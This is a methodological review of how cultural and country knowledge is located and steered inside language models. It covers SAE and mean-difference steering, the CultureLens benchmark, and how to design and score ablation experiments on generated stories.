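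Khanuja and colleagues also chose a steering strength $\alpha$ for each country. They tried four values and kept the smallest one that had a higher average faithfulness score than the prompt naming the country and a fluency score of at least 5 out of 10. They don't mention using separate prompts for this search and the final comparison. If they used the same prompts, part of the advantage comes from the search. Even with this search, steering towards Egypt lost 11 comparisons and won only 5.

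Thailand did best, with 19 wins and 3 losses. Egypt improved to 13 wins and 5 losses when the prompt also named the country. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vector for Egypt contains relevant knowledge but doesn't identify the country well enough. Perhaps it leads the model toward the Middle East in general, and the prompt then supplies "Egypt".

Language models wrote about half of the statements, checked them and judged the results. If the judges associate the same things with Thailand as GPT-4.1 does, they would give high scores to text that mentions those things, whether or not Thais would consider them typical. Khanuja and colleagues did not have people from the target countries rate the texts.

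### Steering without an SAE

A much simpler method, which requires no second network and no selection of units, also works, at least to some extent. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma-2-9B on questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They averaged the states at the last token for each version and used the difference between the two averages as the steering vector.

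The benchmark has questions with two options, one American and one local, such as whether the user is more likely to live in Chicago or Istanbul. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of local answers to prompts in the country's main language. For the United States, the American option counts as the local one.

| Country | No country named | Steered with other countries' average vector | Steered with own vector | Country named |
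|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 89.5 |

A country's own vector closed 25% to 63% of the gap between not naming the country and naming it. The average of the other countries' vectors, which contains nothing derived from the target country, achieved 40% to 84% of that gain. Much of the Turkish vector's effect is therefore not specific to Turkey. The vector seems to make the model answer for whichever country the prompt's language suggests. Khanuja and colleagues subtract the other countries' average, which should remove most of any such shared component. That is a good reason to prefer their vector, but one could do the same subtraction without an SAE.

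Veselovsky and colleagues also subtracted the vector, and the answers shifted towards the United States. The test had only two options, one of which was always American, so any intervention that made the local option less likely would have had the same result. The shift therefore doesn't show that subtracting the vector removed a country from the model.

They then tried steering on open-ended writing, with the 24 prompts that Khanuja and colleagues later reused. GPT-4o judged the steered texts more faithful to the culture and less stereotypical than texts written after a prompt that named the country, and the steered texts also varied more. For Turkish, the average similarity between texts written for the same prompt was 0.396 with no country named, 0.434 with the country named and 0.411 with steering. The abstract of the version published in 2026 puts more emphasis on the loss of diversity,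 and describes a fundamental trade-off between localisation and diversity.

According to language-model judges, an SAE vector and a plain difference of averages both did better than naming the country, in the same model and on the same prompts. Neither study compared the two vectors directly, and the studies used different judges, countries and layers, so their results can't be ranked. They do show that this kind of steering doesn't require an SAE. The SAE adds a list of features that researchers can inspect.

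### Which country a model assumes

Before steering a story towards Ireland, it helps to know where the model would otherwise set it. Khanuja and colleagues measured this by comparing the features that a response evokes with each country's prototype. They subtracted the average prototype $\mu$ from both and computed the cosine similarity:

$$\text{closeness}(y, c) = \cos\big(a(y) - \mu,\ p_c - \mu\big)$$

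Here $a(y)$ denotes the response's feature activations and $p_c$ the prototype of country $c$. In the toy example, a response about a warm cup of tea has closeness 0.96 to the United Kingdom and −0.28 to Japan. The default mentioned earlier is based on this measure. When the prompt named no country, 33.1% of Gemma-2-9B's responses were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom, whereas an even split would give each label about 4.5%.

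When the prompts named each of the 22 countries in turn, the shares fell only to 19.8% and 15.5%. In the most balanced steered condition, they were 13.1% and 10.7%. This improvement is hard to interpret because the measure uses the same features that steering changes. If the activations came from the steered model as it wrote, the score would partly reflect the intervention. Khanuja and colleagues don't say whether they ran the finished text through an unsteered model.

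Also, some responses may not reflect any particular country. A poem about a lighthouse will still be closest to one of the 22 prototypes, even if nothing in it is specific to a country. The classifier that recognised countries from statements that didn't name them (53.2% macro-F1) worked on text with cultural content, so its result doesn't show that the nearest prototype is meaningful for text without such content.

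*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence for an American default. It introduces CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 situations in 75 countries, based on descriptions of social customs in the Cultural Atlas, a reference work. In one situation, a guest hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party, and the question is what the host should do with it. The documented custom in Indonesia is to put it aside and open it later.

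Arif and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B on each situation with and without the country's name, and compared the states just before the answer. They measured how far naming the country moves the state:

$$\sigma = \frac{\|h_{\text{country named}} - h_{\text{no country}}\|}{\|h_{\text{no country}}\|}$$

Of the 75 countries, the United States had the smallest average shift in all three models. Its shift was 52%, 54% and 73% of the average for the 70 countries that remain after excluding five English-speaking ones (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand; Ireland is among the 70). Countries with larger shifts tended to gain more from being named, with rank correlations of 0.56, 0.49 and 0.65. This suggests that when no country is named, a model is already in a state close to the one it would be in if the prompt named the United States.

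The models' advice shows the same pattern. When no country was named, it matched the documented custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for the five English-speaking countries than for the others. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. When the advice was wrong and no country had been named, it usually fit an office where people are direct and punctual and everyone goes by first names.

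But the strength of the American default varies between tests. In Veselovsky and colleagues' English questions with no country named, Gemma-2-9B chose the American option only 59.9% of the time. All of the CultureLens prompts were in English too, so the American state could be the model's default only in English. Advice about presents also doesn't show which country a model would choose as the setting for a story about a wedding.

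The states also contain more than a default. Countries whose people give similar answers in the World Values Survey tend to have similar states. Arif and colleagues compared the distances between 43 countries in each model with the distances between them in the survey. The rank correlations were 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and fell to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44 after they removed the effect of geography.

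### Picking an answer is easier than writing one

CultureLens presents the same situations in two formats. The model either picks one of two actions or writes its own advice, which two language models judge for whether it matches the documented custom. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Picks the right action: no country | Picks the right action: country named | Writes matching advice: no country | Writes matching advice: country named |
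|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9 | 75.6 | 43.7 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 83.7 | 40.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 75.9 | 87.3 | 51.9 | 74.5 |

Naming the country changed what the models wrote much more than it changed their multiple-choice answers. When a model picked the right action for a named country, its written advice matched that action in only 65% of cases for Llama, 69% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do in open-ended writing.

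Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Of 60 written answers that the judges had marked as partly matching, 36 gave accurate advice about the country but left out the custom in question. For example, when asked about a free weekend in Hungary, Gemma suggested thermal baths and museums but didn't mention family. This is a reasonable answer, but a multiple-choice format would have shown Gemma the missing option. The judges were also stricter than people. In a sample of responses, they counted about 49% as matching, while people counted 59%.

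The same change can affect multiple-choice scores and writing differently. In Yamamoto and colleagues' study, masking culture neurons affected multiple-choice scores more, while in CultureLens, naming the country affected writing more.

### A feature that predicts behaviour without controlling it

Arif and colleagues also tested directly whether a feature that predicts a model's behaviour controls it. They used prompts that name a country and then state a false custom, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately. They counted a model as resisting when its written advice followed the real custom anyway. Llama resisted in 17.6% of cases, Gemma in 16.2% and Qwen in 42.9%.

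They then ran the states through published SAEs and looked for features that predict resistance before the model writes its answer. From layer 34 of Qwen's 64 layers onwards, a single feature predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for a linear classifier on the whole state. The feature at layer 34 was active on 89% of the answers that showed resistance and 37% of those that didn't.

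This feature tracks whether Qwen is about to depart from what the prompt says, not a country or whether the stated custom is false. When the stated custom was true, the feature was active on 65% of the answers that departed from it and 17% of those that followed it. The result is evidence about how far one can trust a predictive feature, not about units for Indonesia or Ireland.

Arif and colleagues then changed the feature while Qwen wrote its answers to 200 prompts.

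| Intervention | Answers that resist the false custom (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| Feature switched off | 46.2 |
| Random feature switched off | 46.0 |
| Feature switched on | 49.5 |
| Random feature switched on | 46.0 |
| Feature switched on at three times the value | 49.5 |
| Random feature switched on at three times the value | 44.8 |

Switching the feature off had no effect on the rate of resistance. Switching it on raised the rate by 3.5 points more than switching on a random feature did, but the 95% interval reaches zero. Although the interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, they didn't clearly change the behaviour that the feature predicts.

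Other interventions did change Qwen's behaviour. When Arif and colleagues erased the false custom from its internal states before layer 24, resistance rose from 47.0% to 76.5%. Adding a sentence in which the user doubts the custom raised resistance from 48.0% to 91.0%. They infer that by layer 34, many directions carry the decision and the feature only reflects it. Redundancy among expert neurons in GPT-2 would have a similar effect.

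In Llama, selecting parts of the model by their effect worked far better. Arif and colleagues stopped individual attention heads from attending to the false custom and measured how much this raised the probability of a prepared correct answer relative to a prepared wrong one. They then blocked the eight heads with the largest effect while the model generated free text on new prompts. Resistance rose from 18.0% to 46.5%, compared with 20.5% when they blocked eight random heads.

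The same procedure worked less well in Gemma. Its eight heads accounted for 57% of the effect that blocking all heads in the relevant layers had on the probabilities of the prepared answers, but only 21% of the effect on written answers. So even a unit selected for its causal effect on probabilities may affect generated text much less.

Llama and Gemma also had no feature comparable to Qwen's. Their best single features reached AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.66. Using all active features raised these to 0.72 and 0.79, but a classifier on the original state reached 0.78 and 0.83, so the SAEs had lost some of the signal needed for this fine distinction. At almost every layer, the SAEs' reconstruction error was larger than the variation in the state between prompts.

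### What a feature's label can tell

Khanuja and colleagues found SAE features with appealing descriptions, which were generated automatically and come from the website Neuronpedia. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil. A tea feature is active for 18 of the 22 labels, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. England, Scotland, Ireland and the United Kingdom share a feature for British culture, which may reflect how web text treats Ireland more than it reflects Irish culture. If the vector for Ireland includes that feature, steering towards Ireland could easily produce a British story.

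Russia's most distinctive features concern sanctions and international relations, while those of Italy and France concern food. Russia was also the only country that needed a strength as high as 1.0, and its steered texts won 10 comparisons and lost 10. Features about sanctions may be of little use in a recipe or a bedtime story, but this is a guess from the labels, since Khanuja and colleagues didn't steer with the sanctions features alone or without them.

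Such labels describe the text that activates a feature. They don't show that the feature has a corresponding effect, and steering with thousands of features at once doesn't test whether it does. For example, "resists false customs" would be a fairly good description of when Qwen's feature activates but a wrong prediction of its effect.

The match is better for languages. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found features strongly tied to one language, and ablating them substantially reduced the model's abilities only in that language. Some languages had several such features, and ablating them together had a greater effect than ablating them one at a time. Country features might be redundant in the same way, so zeroing only the best "Ireland" feature might change little.

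The available comparisons don't show that SAE features control countries better than neurons. SAE features were no better at changing the country of a city. For steering free text towards a language, *CLaS-Bench* found that a plain direction did slightly better than neurons, which suggests that any advantage of SAE features over neurons comes partly from using directions rather than from the SAE itself. For steering free text towards a country, language-model judges found that SAE features worked, but the one large experiment with neurons had no unforced text for comparison. The evidence on ablation is stronger for neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues showed that masking culture neurons lowers scores on cultural questions, while Khanuja and colleagues did not ablate their country features.

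## How should one test whether ablation changes generated text?

The most direct test is to have a model write stories from the same prompts with and without its Ireland units, and compare how many have Irish content. But ablation can also make a text vaguer, more repetitive or just different, and any of these changes can look like a loss of Irish content.

### Separate data for finding units and testing them

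*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes exploratory experiments, which look for parts of a model that might matter, from confirmatory ones, which check a hypothesis about them. Ranking neurons on labelled sentences is exploratory, so researchers should confirm the selection on sentences from other sources and another period before ablating any neurons.

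*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* ran a similar test on 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. The top 1% of units found on one half of the sentence pairs overlapped by 63% to 95% with the top 1% found on the other half, compared with about 1% for arbitrary labels. Ablating the units found on one half lowered accuracy on the other half by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the consistency of a phenomenon's units was not significantly linked to the drop in accuracy, so finding the same units with a second set of sentences can't replace ablating them.

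The stories need a separate set of prompts, which can name the country ("Write a story about a wedding in Ireland"), imply it ("a wedding in Galway") or leave it open ("a wedding"). Open prompts come closest to showing where a model sets its stories by default, but they are hard to use for Ireland. If 2% of the stories are Irish, 400 prompts produce only eight of them, too few to distinguish a halving from chance. Open prompts would be more practical for testing a country that the model often chooses, such as the United States.

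*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when writing long lists. The researchers chose a few neurons or larger components to edit in each of four models (over a thousand neurons in one case). They then kept those choices fixed while generating complete answers to reworded and new prompts with new random seeds. The number of looping answers fell from 46 to 12 out of 384.

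Single-token results can be misleading about which layers to edit. In the smallest model, removing layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the probability of the next repeated token, but the edits that worked best on whole answers were in layers 10 and 12. The CultureLens gap between choosing an action and writing advice is another reason to score whole texts.

### What to put in place of the unit's value

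Ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value, which can itself do damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish "deletion", the loss of information about the input, from "spoofing", the insertion of misleading information. If a unit is usually near 2 and rises to 3 on Irish text, setting it to 0 deletes the Irish signal but also inserts an unusual value. If a unit is usually at 0 and rises to 3 on 2% of tokens, its mean is 0.06, so zero ablation and mean ablation are almost the same.

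Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. MLP neurons are an exception, since a neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream. The mean can also be an unusual value. A unit that is at 0 on half of all tokens and at 4 on the rest has a mean of 2, which never occurs naturally.

The effect of mean ablation also depends on the reference texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the method deletes only information that varies across those texts. If all the texts are about Ireland, the mean preserves the Irish signal and the ablation may do very little. The reference texts should therefore cover many countries and include many passages that aren't about any country.

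Resample ablation copies the unit's value from another, randomly chosen text. As with swaps between cities, each value is natural but the combination may not be. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. For stories, it would make sense to copy all the ablated units from the same position in a single source text, so that at least their values fit together. A source text about Scotland might move the story to Scotland, which would be spoofing, so most source texts should not be about any country.

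Li and Janson compared zero, mean and resampling ablation on whole attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. They also searched for the constant value that disturbed the model's predictions least. For the median component, inserting this constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured with those three methods therefore came from the values they inserted, not from the information they removed.

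Mean ablation can disrupt a model more than zero ablation. When Haider and colleagues replaced residual-stream coordinates with their means, perplexity rose by 7.4 to 8.8, compared with 4.6 to 5.8 for zeroing. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results, while *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar drops with both methods when ablating five attention heads. It is safest to choose one method as the main test in advance and report results for all three.

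Measuring how far the edited state is from normal states doesn't reveal whether an ablation is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways are inactive on the benchmark's prompts but can produce the expected answer if an intervention activates them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying which interventions had worked through a hidden pathway.

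Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers, which keeps each later neuron within its range in ordinary runs and measures how much of the effect disappears. The check worked well when individual neurons had left their usual ranges, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual. If it restored the Irish content of ablated stories, the loss of that content would probably be an artefact. However, Liu and Chen tested choices between two words, not stories.

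### Which other units to ablate

For each prompt, one should also generate a story with the unmodified model, under the same conditions as the ablated run. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes an unmodified run in every batch. In its lower-precision experiments, changing the batch size and the way the model was run shifted token scores by as much as 0.125 to 0.5, depending on the model. Shifts of that size can change which word a model picks, and therefore the rest of the story, even without ablation.

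The other comparisons involve ablating different units on the same prompts.

| Units ablated for comparison | Explanation if Irish content falls just as much |
|---|---|
| Random units, matched by layer and size | General damage to the model |
| Norway's units | Loss of country content in general |
| Units that respond to the name "Ireland" | The model no longer responds to the name |
| Language units | The language of the text has changed |

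Matching by layer means taking as many random units from each layer as there are country units in that layer. Matching by size means choosing random units that typically add about as much to the residual stream as the country units do. Without matching by size, most of the random units may add so little that removing them would hardly affect any text.

A comparison with random units can't show on its own that the target units are specific to Ireland. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected the parts of five models that mattered most for each of six tasks. They then measured how much more a task's performance dropped when they ablated its own parts than when they ablated other tasks' parts, on average. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating them usually did more damage than ablating random parts, but with one selection method the difference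 between a task's own parts and other tasks' parts was only 0.7 points. For neurons, it was 29.4 points. The equivalent for Ireland is the fall in Irish content from ablating Ireland's units minus the average fall from ablating other countries' units. Norway and Kenya are better comparisons than Scotland, which probably shares units with Ireland.

A unit that responds as strongly to sentences about the composer John Ireland as to sentences about the country is probably detecting the name. Wilam (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for Python code in *Calibrated concept profiles*, subtracting neurons' response to the word "for" in places such as comments from their response to a "for" loop.

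Namazifard and Galke ablated language units, culture units and units in both sets separately, and the same division would work here. A program should also identify the language of every story, as Gurgurov and colleagues did with FastText.

A fluency check is still necessary, because the target units may matter more to writing in general than the random ones. It could measure the untouched model's perplexity on the ablated model's stories, their length and how repetitive they are. No single measure is enough, since repetitive text can have very low perplexity. Lazaridis and colleagues also ran general benchmarks such as grade-school mathematics, which can reveal damage that doesn't show in a short story.

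### Why one random set is not enough

Removing a typical neuron has little effect, but *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model collapse completely. If a random set included some of them, ablating it would remove Irish content along with everything else, and the Ireland units would seem harmless by comparison. Similarly, when *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed random sets of layers, its results varied widely over five trials because some of the sets included critical early layers.

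The effect of ablating random units can vary widely from one set to another. In an image model studied in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), ablating 140 selected channels reduced a measure of the model's response to an illusion by 43.8%. Across 500 random sets of 140 channels, the average reduction was 4.7%, but the middle 95% of the results ranged from an increase of 21% to a reduction of 28%. Comparing the selected channels with only one random set could therefore have greatly overstated or understated how much their effect differed from that of random channels.

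The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. With $n$ random sets, the target ablation would have the largest effect by chance with probability $1/(n+1)$. That is 1 in 6 for the five random edits that Lazaridis and colleagues used for each model, 1 in 11 for the ten random sets that Yamamoto and colleagues used, and 1 in 20 for 19 sets.

### Scoring country content

Counting the word "Ireland" takes little effort and is easy to check, but it misses a story set in Galway that never mentions the country by name. It also counts a story that says its heroine has never been to Ireland. If the prompt contains "Ireland", the model may repeat the name without adding anything Irish, so the count should exclude the name and any other words copied from the prompt.

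Linking entities to countries, as Faisal and Anastasopoulos did, would detect mentions of Galway or Irish politicians. It can misidentify ambiguous names, such as Cork or Georgia, and it misses food, customs and turns of phrase that don't involve a named entity. A classifier can learn to recognise these, but it needs a "no country" option. It should also be trained on different sentences from those used to select the units, because otherwise it may rely on the same accidental features as the units.

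Language models can judge where a whole story takes place and whether its details are right. The judge shouldn't know which stories came from an ablated model, and people should check a sample from each condition. Suppose the judge recognises 82% of Irish stories and wrongly labels 5% of the others as Irish. If the true share is $p$, the measured share is

$$0.05 + (0.82 - 0.05)\,p$$

so a true fall of 15 points appears as 11.6. That error is fairly harmless, because it only makes the effect look smaller. But suppose ablation makes the stories vaguer without moving any of them out of Ireland, and the judge now recognises only 70% of the Irish ones. With 60% truly Irish in both conditions, the measured share would fall from 51% to 44%. This fall of seven points would come entirely from the judge.

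Such vagueness is a realistic worry. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed some of the weights in small models. They had a language model label the outputs for symptoms adapted from tests for aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. An earlier study had validated this scoring against experts on 561 texts. Zeroing MLP weights more often caused unclear meaning, short or formulaic phrases and drifting off topic than zeroing attention weights did. Since many country units are MLP neurons, ablating them might remove Irish details by making the text vaguer.

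It would help to sort the stories into four groups: set in Ireland, set in another country, set in no recognisable country, and unreadable. If the share set in Ireland falls and the share set in other countries rises by the same amount, the settings have probably shifted to other countries. If the share with no recognisable country rises instead, the settings may just have become vaguer.

Different wording alone is not evidence of a change in country content. If each prompt has a 60% chance of producing an Irish story, two independent runs of the untouched model will disagree on whether the story is Irish in

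$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$$

of cases. What matters is whether the changes go mostly in one direction. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) avoids this randomness by always choosing the most probable token, but that gives only one story per prompt. With random sampling, using the same seeds in every condition keeps the stories identical until the ablation first changes a word.

### An invented example

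The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes one story for each of 400 prompts that imply Ireland without naming it. With no units ablated, 60% of the stories are Irish. Ablating the Ireland units lowers the share to 45%, and ablating a matched random set lowers it to 58%. The specific effect is

$$(60 - 45) - (60 - 58) = 13 \text{ points}$$

The untouched share cancels out, so the interval can come from comparing the two ablated stories for each prompt.

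| | Irish with target units ablated | Not Irish with target units ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Irish with random units ablated | 140 | 92 |
| Not Irish with random units ablated | 40 | 128 |

Only the 92 and 40 prompts with different results contribute to the effect, which is $(92 - 40)/400 = 0.13$. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(92 + 40)/400 - 0.13^2}{400}} = 0.028$$

and the 95% interval is $0.13 \pm 1.96 \times 0.028$, or about 7.5 to 18.5 points. Treating the two groups of stories as unrelated would give a wider interval, from 6.1 to 19.9 points. If the 400 prompts were really 40 prompts reworded ten times each, the results within each group would be similar and both intervals would be too narrow. One could then draw 40 groups at random with replacement, recompute the effect, repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

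The interval covers variation between prompts but not between random sets. Suppose the researchers try 20 random sets, which average 58% and range from 52% to 63%. The target result of 45% is below all of them, which would happen by chance about once in 21 times. If the random sets ranged from 35% to 65%, the same 13-point gap between the target result and the average would be weak evidence.

The interval should be two-sided. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activations distinguish literary from AI-generated prose, and removing such neurons often made the model's own prose more literary. Ablating Ireland units could likewise make stories more Irish.

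### Telling different kinds of unit apart

Comparing results across prompts and scores can suggest what the units do. The table uses made-up numbers to show how far each score falls, in percentage points, after subtracting the effect of ablating random units. "Correct details" is the share of stories with at least one accurate Irish detail that wasn't in the prompt.

| Kind of unit | Irish setting: country named | Irish setting: country implied | Correct details: country implied | Irish setting: country implied, likely backups also ablated |
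|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name detector | 18 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Store of facts | 2 | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| Redundant unit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

Ablating a unit that detects a country's name mostly affects prompts that contain the name. The model might still copy the word "Ireland" from the prompt into the story, so counting names could miss the effect. If the ablated units instead store facts about Ireland, the model still sets most stories there but gets fewer details right. Some stories may also move elsewhere when the prompt only implies the setting, for example by mentioning Galway, because the model needs the fact that Galway is in Ireland.

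Ablating a redundant unit appears to have no effect unless its backups are ablated too. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough to turn on the output. Self-repair by later layers can also hide a unit's effect. To test for redundancy, one can generate stories under four conditions, with neither of two sets of units ablated, only the first, only the second, and both. If ablating the first set lowers the Irish share by 1 point, the second by 2 and both together by 16, then 13 points come from the interaction.

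Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove for simplified networks that changing one place at a time can entirely miss interactions between places. These interactions aren't always large. When the researchers changed an earlier attention head in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, a later head's effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. Testing country units for redundancy gets harder as the number of possible backups grows, because ablating more units does more general damage and requires larger random sets for comparison.
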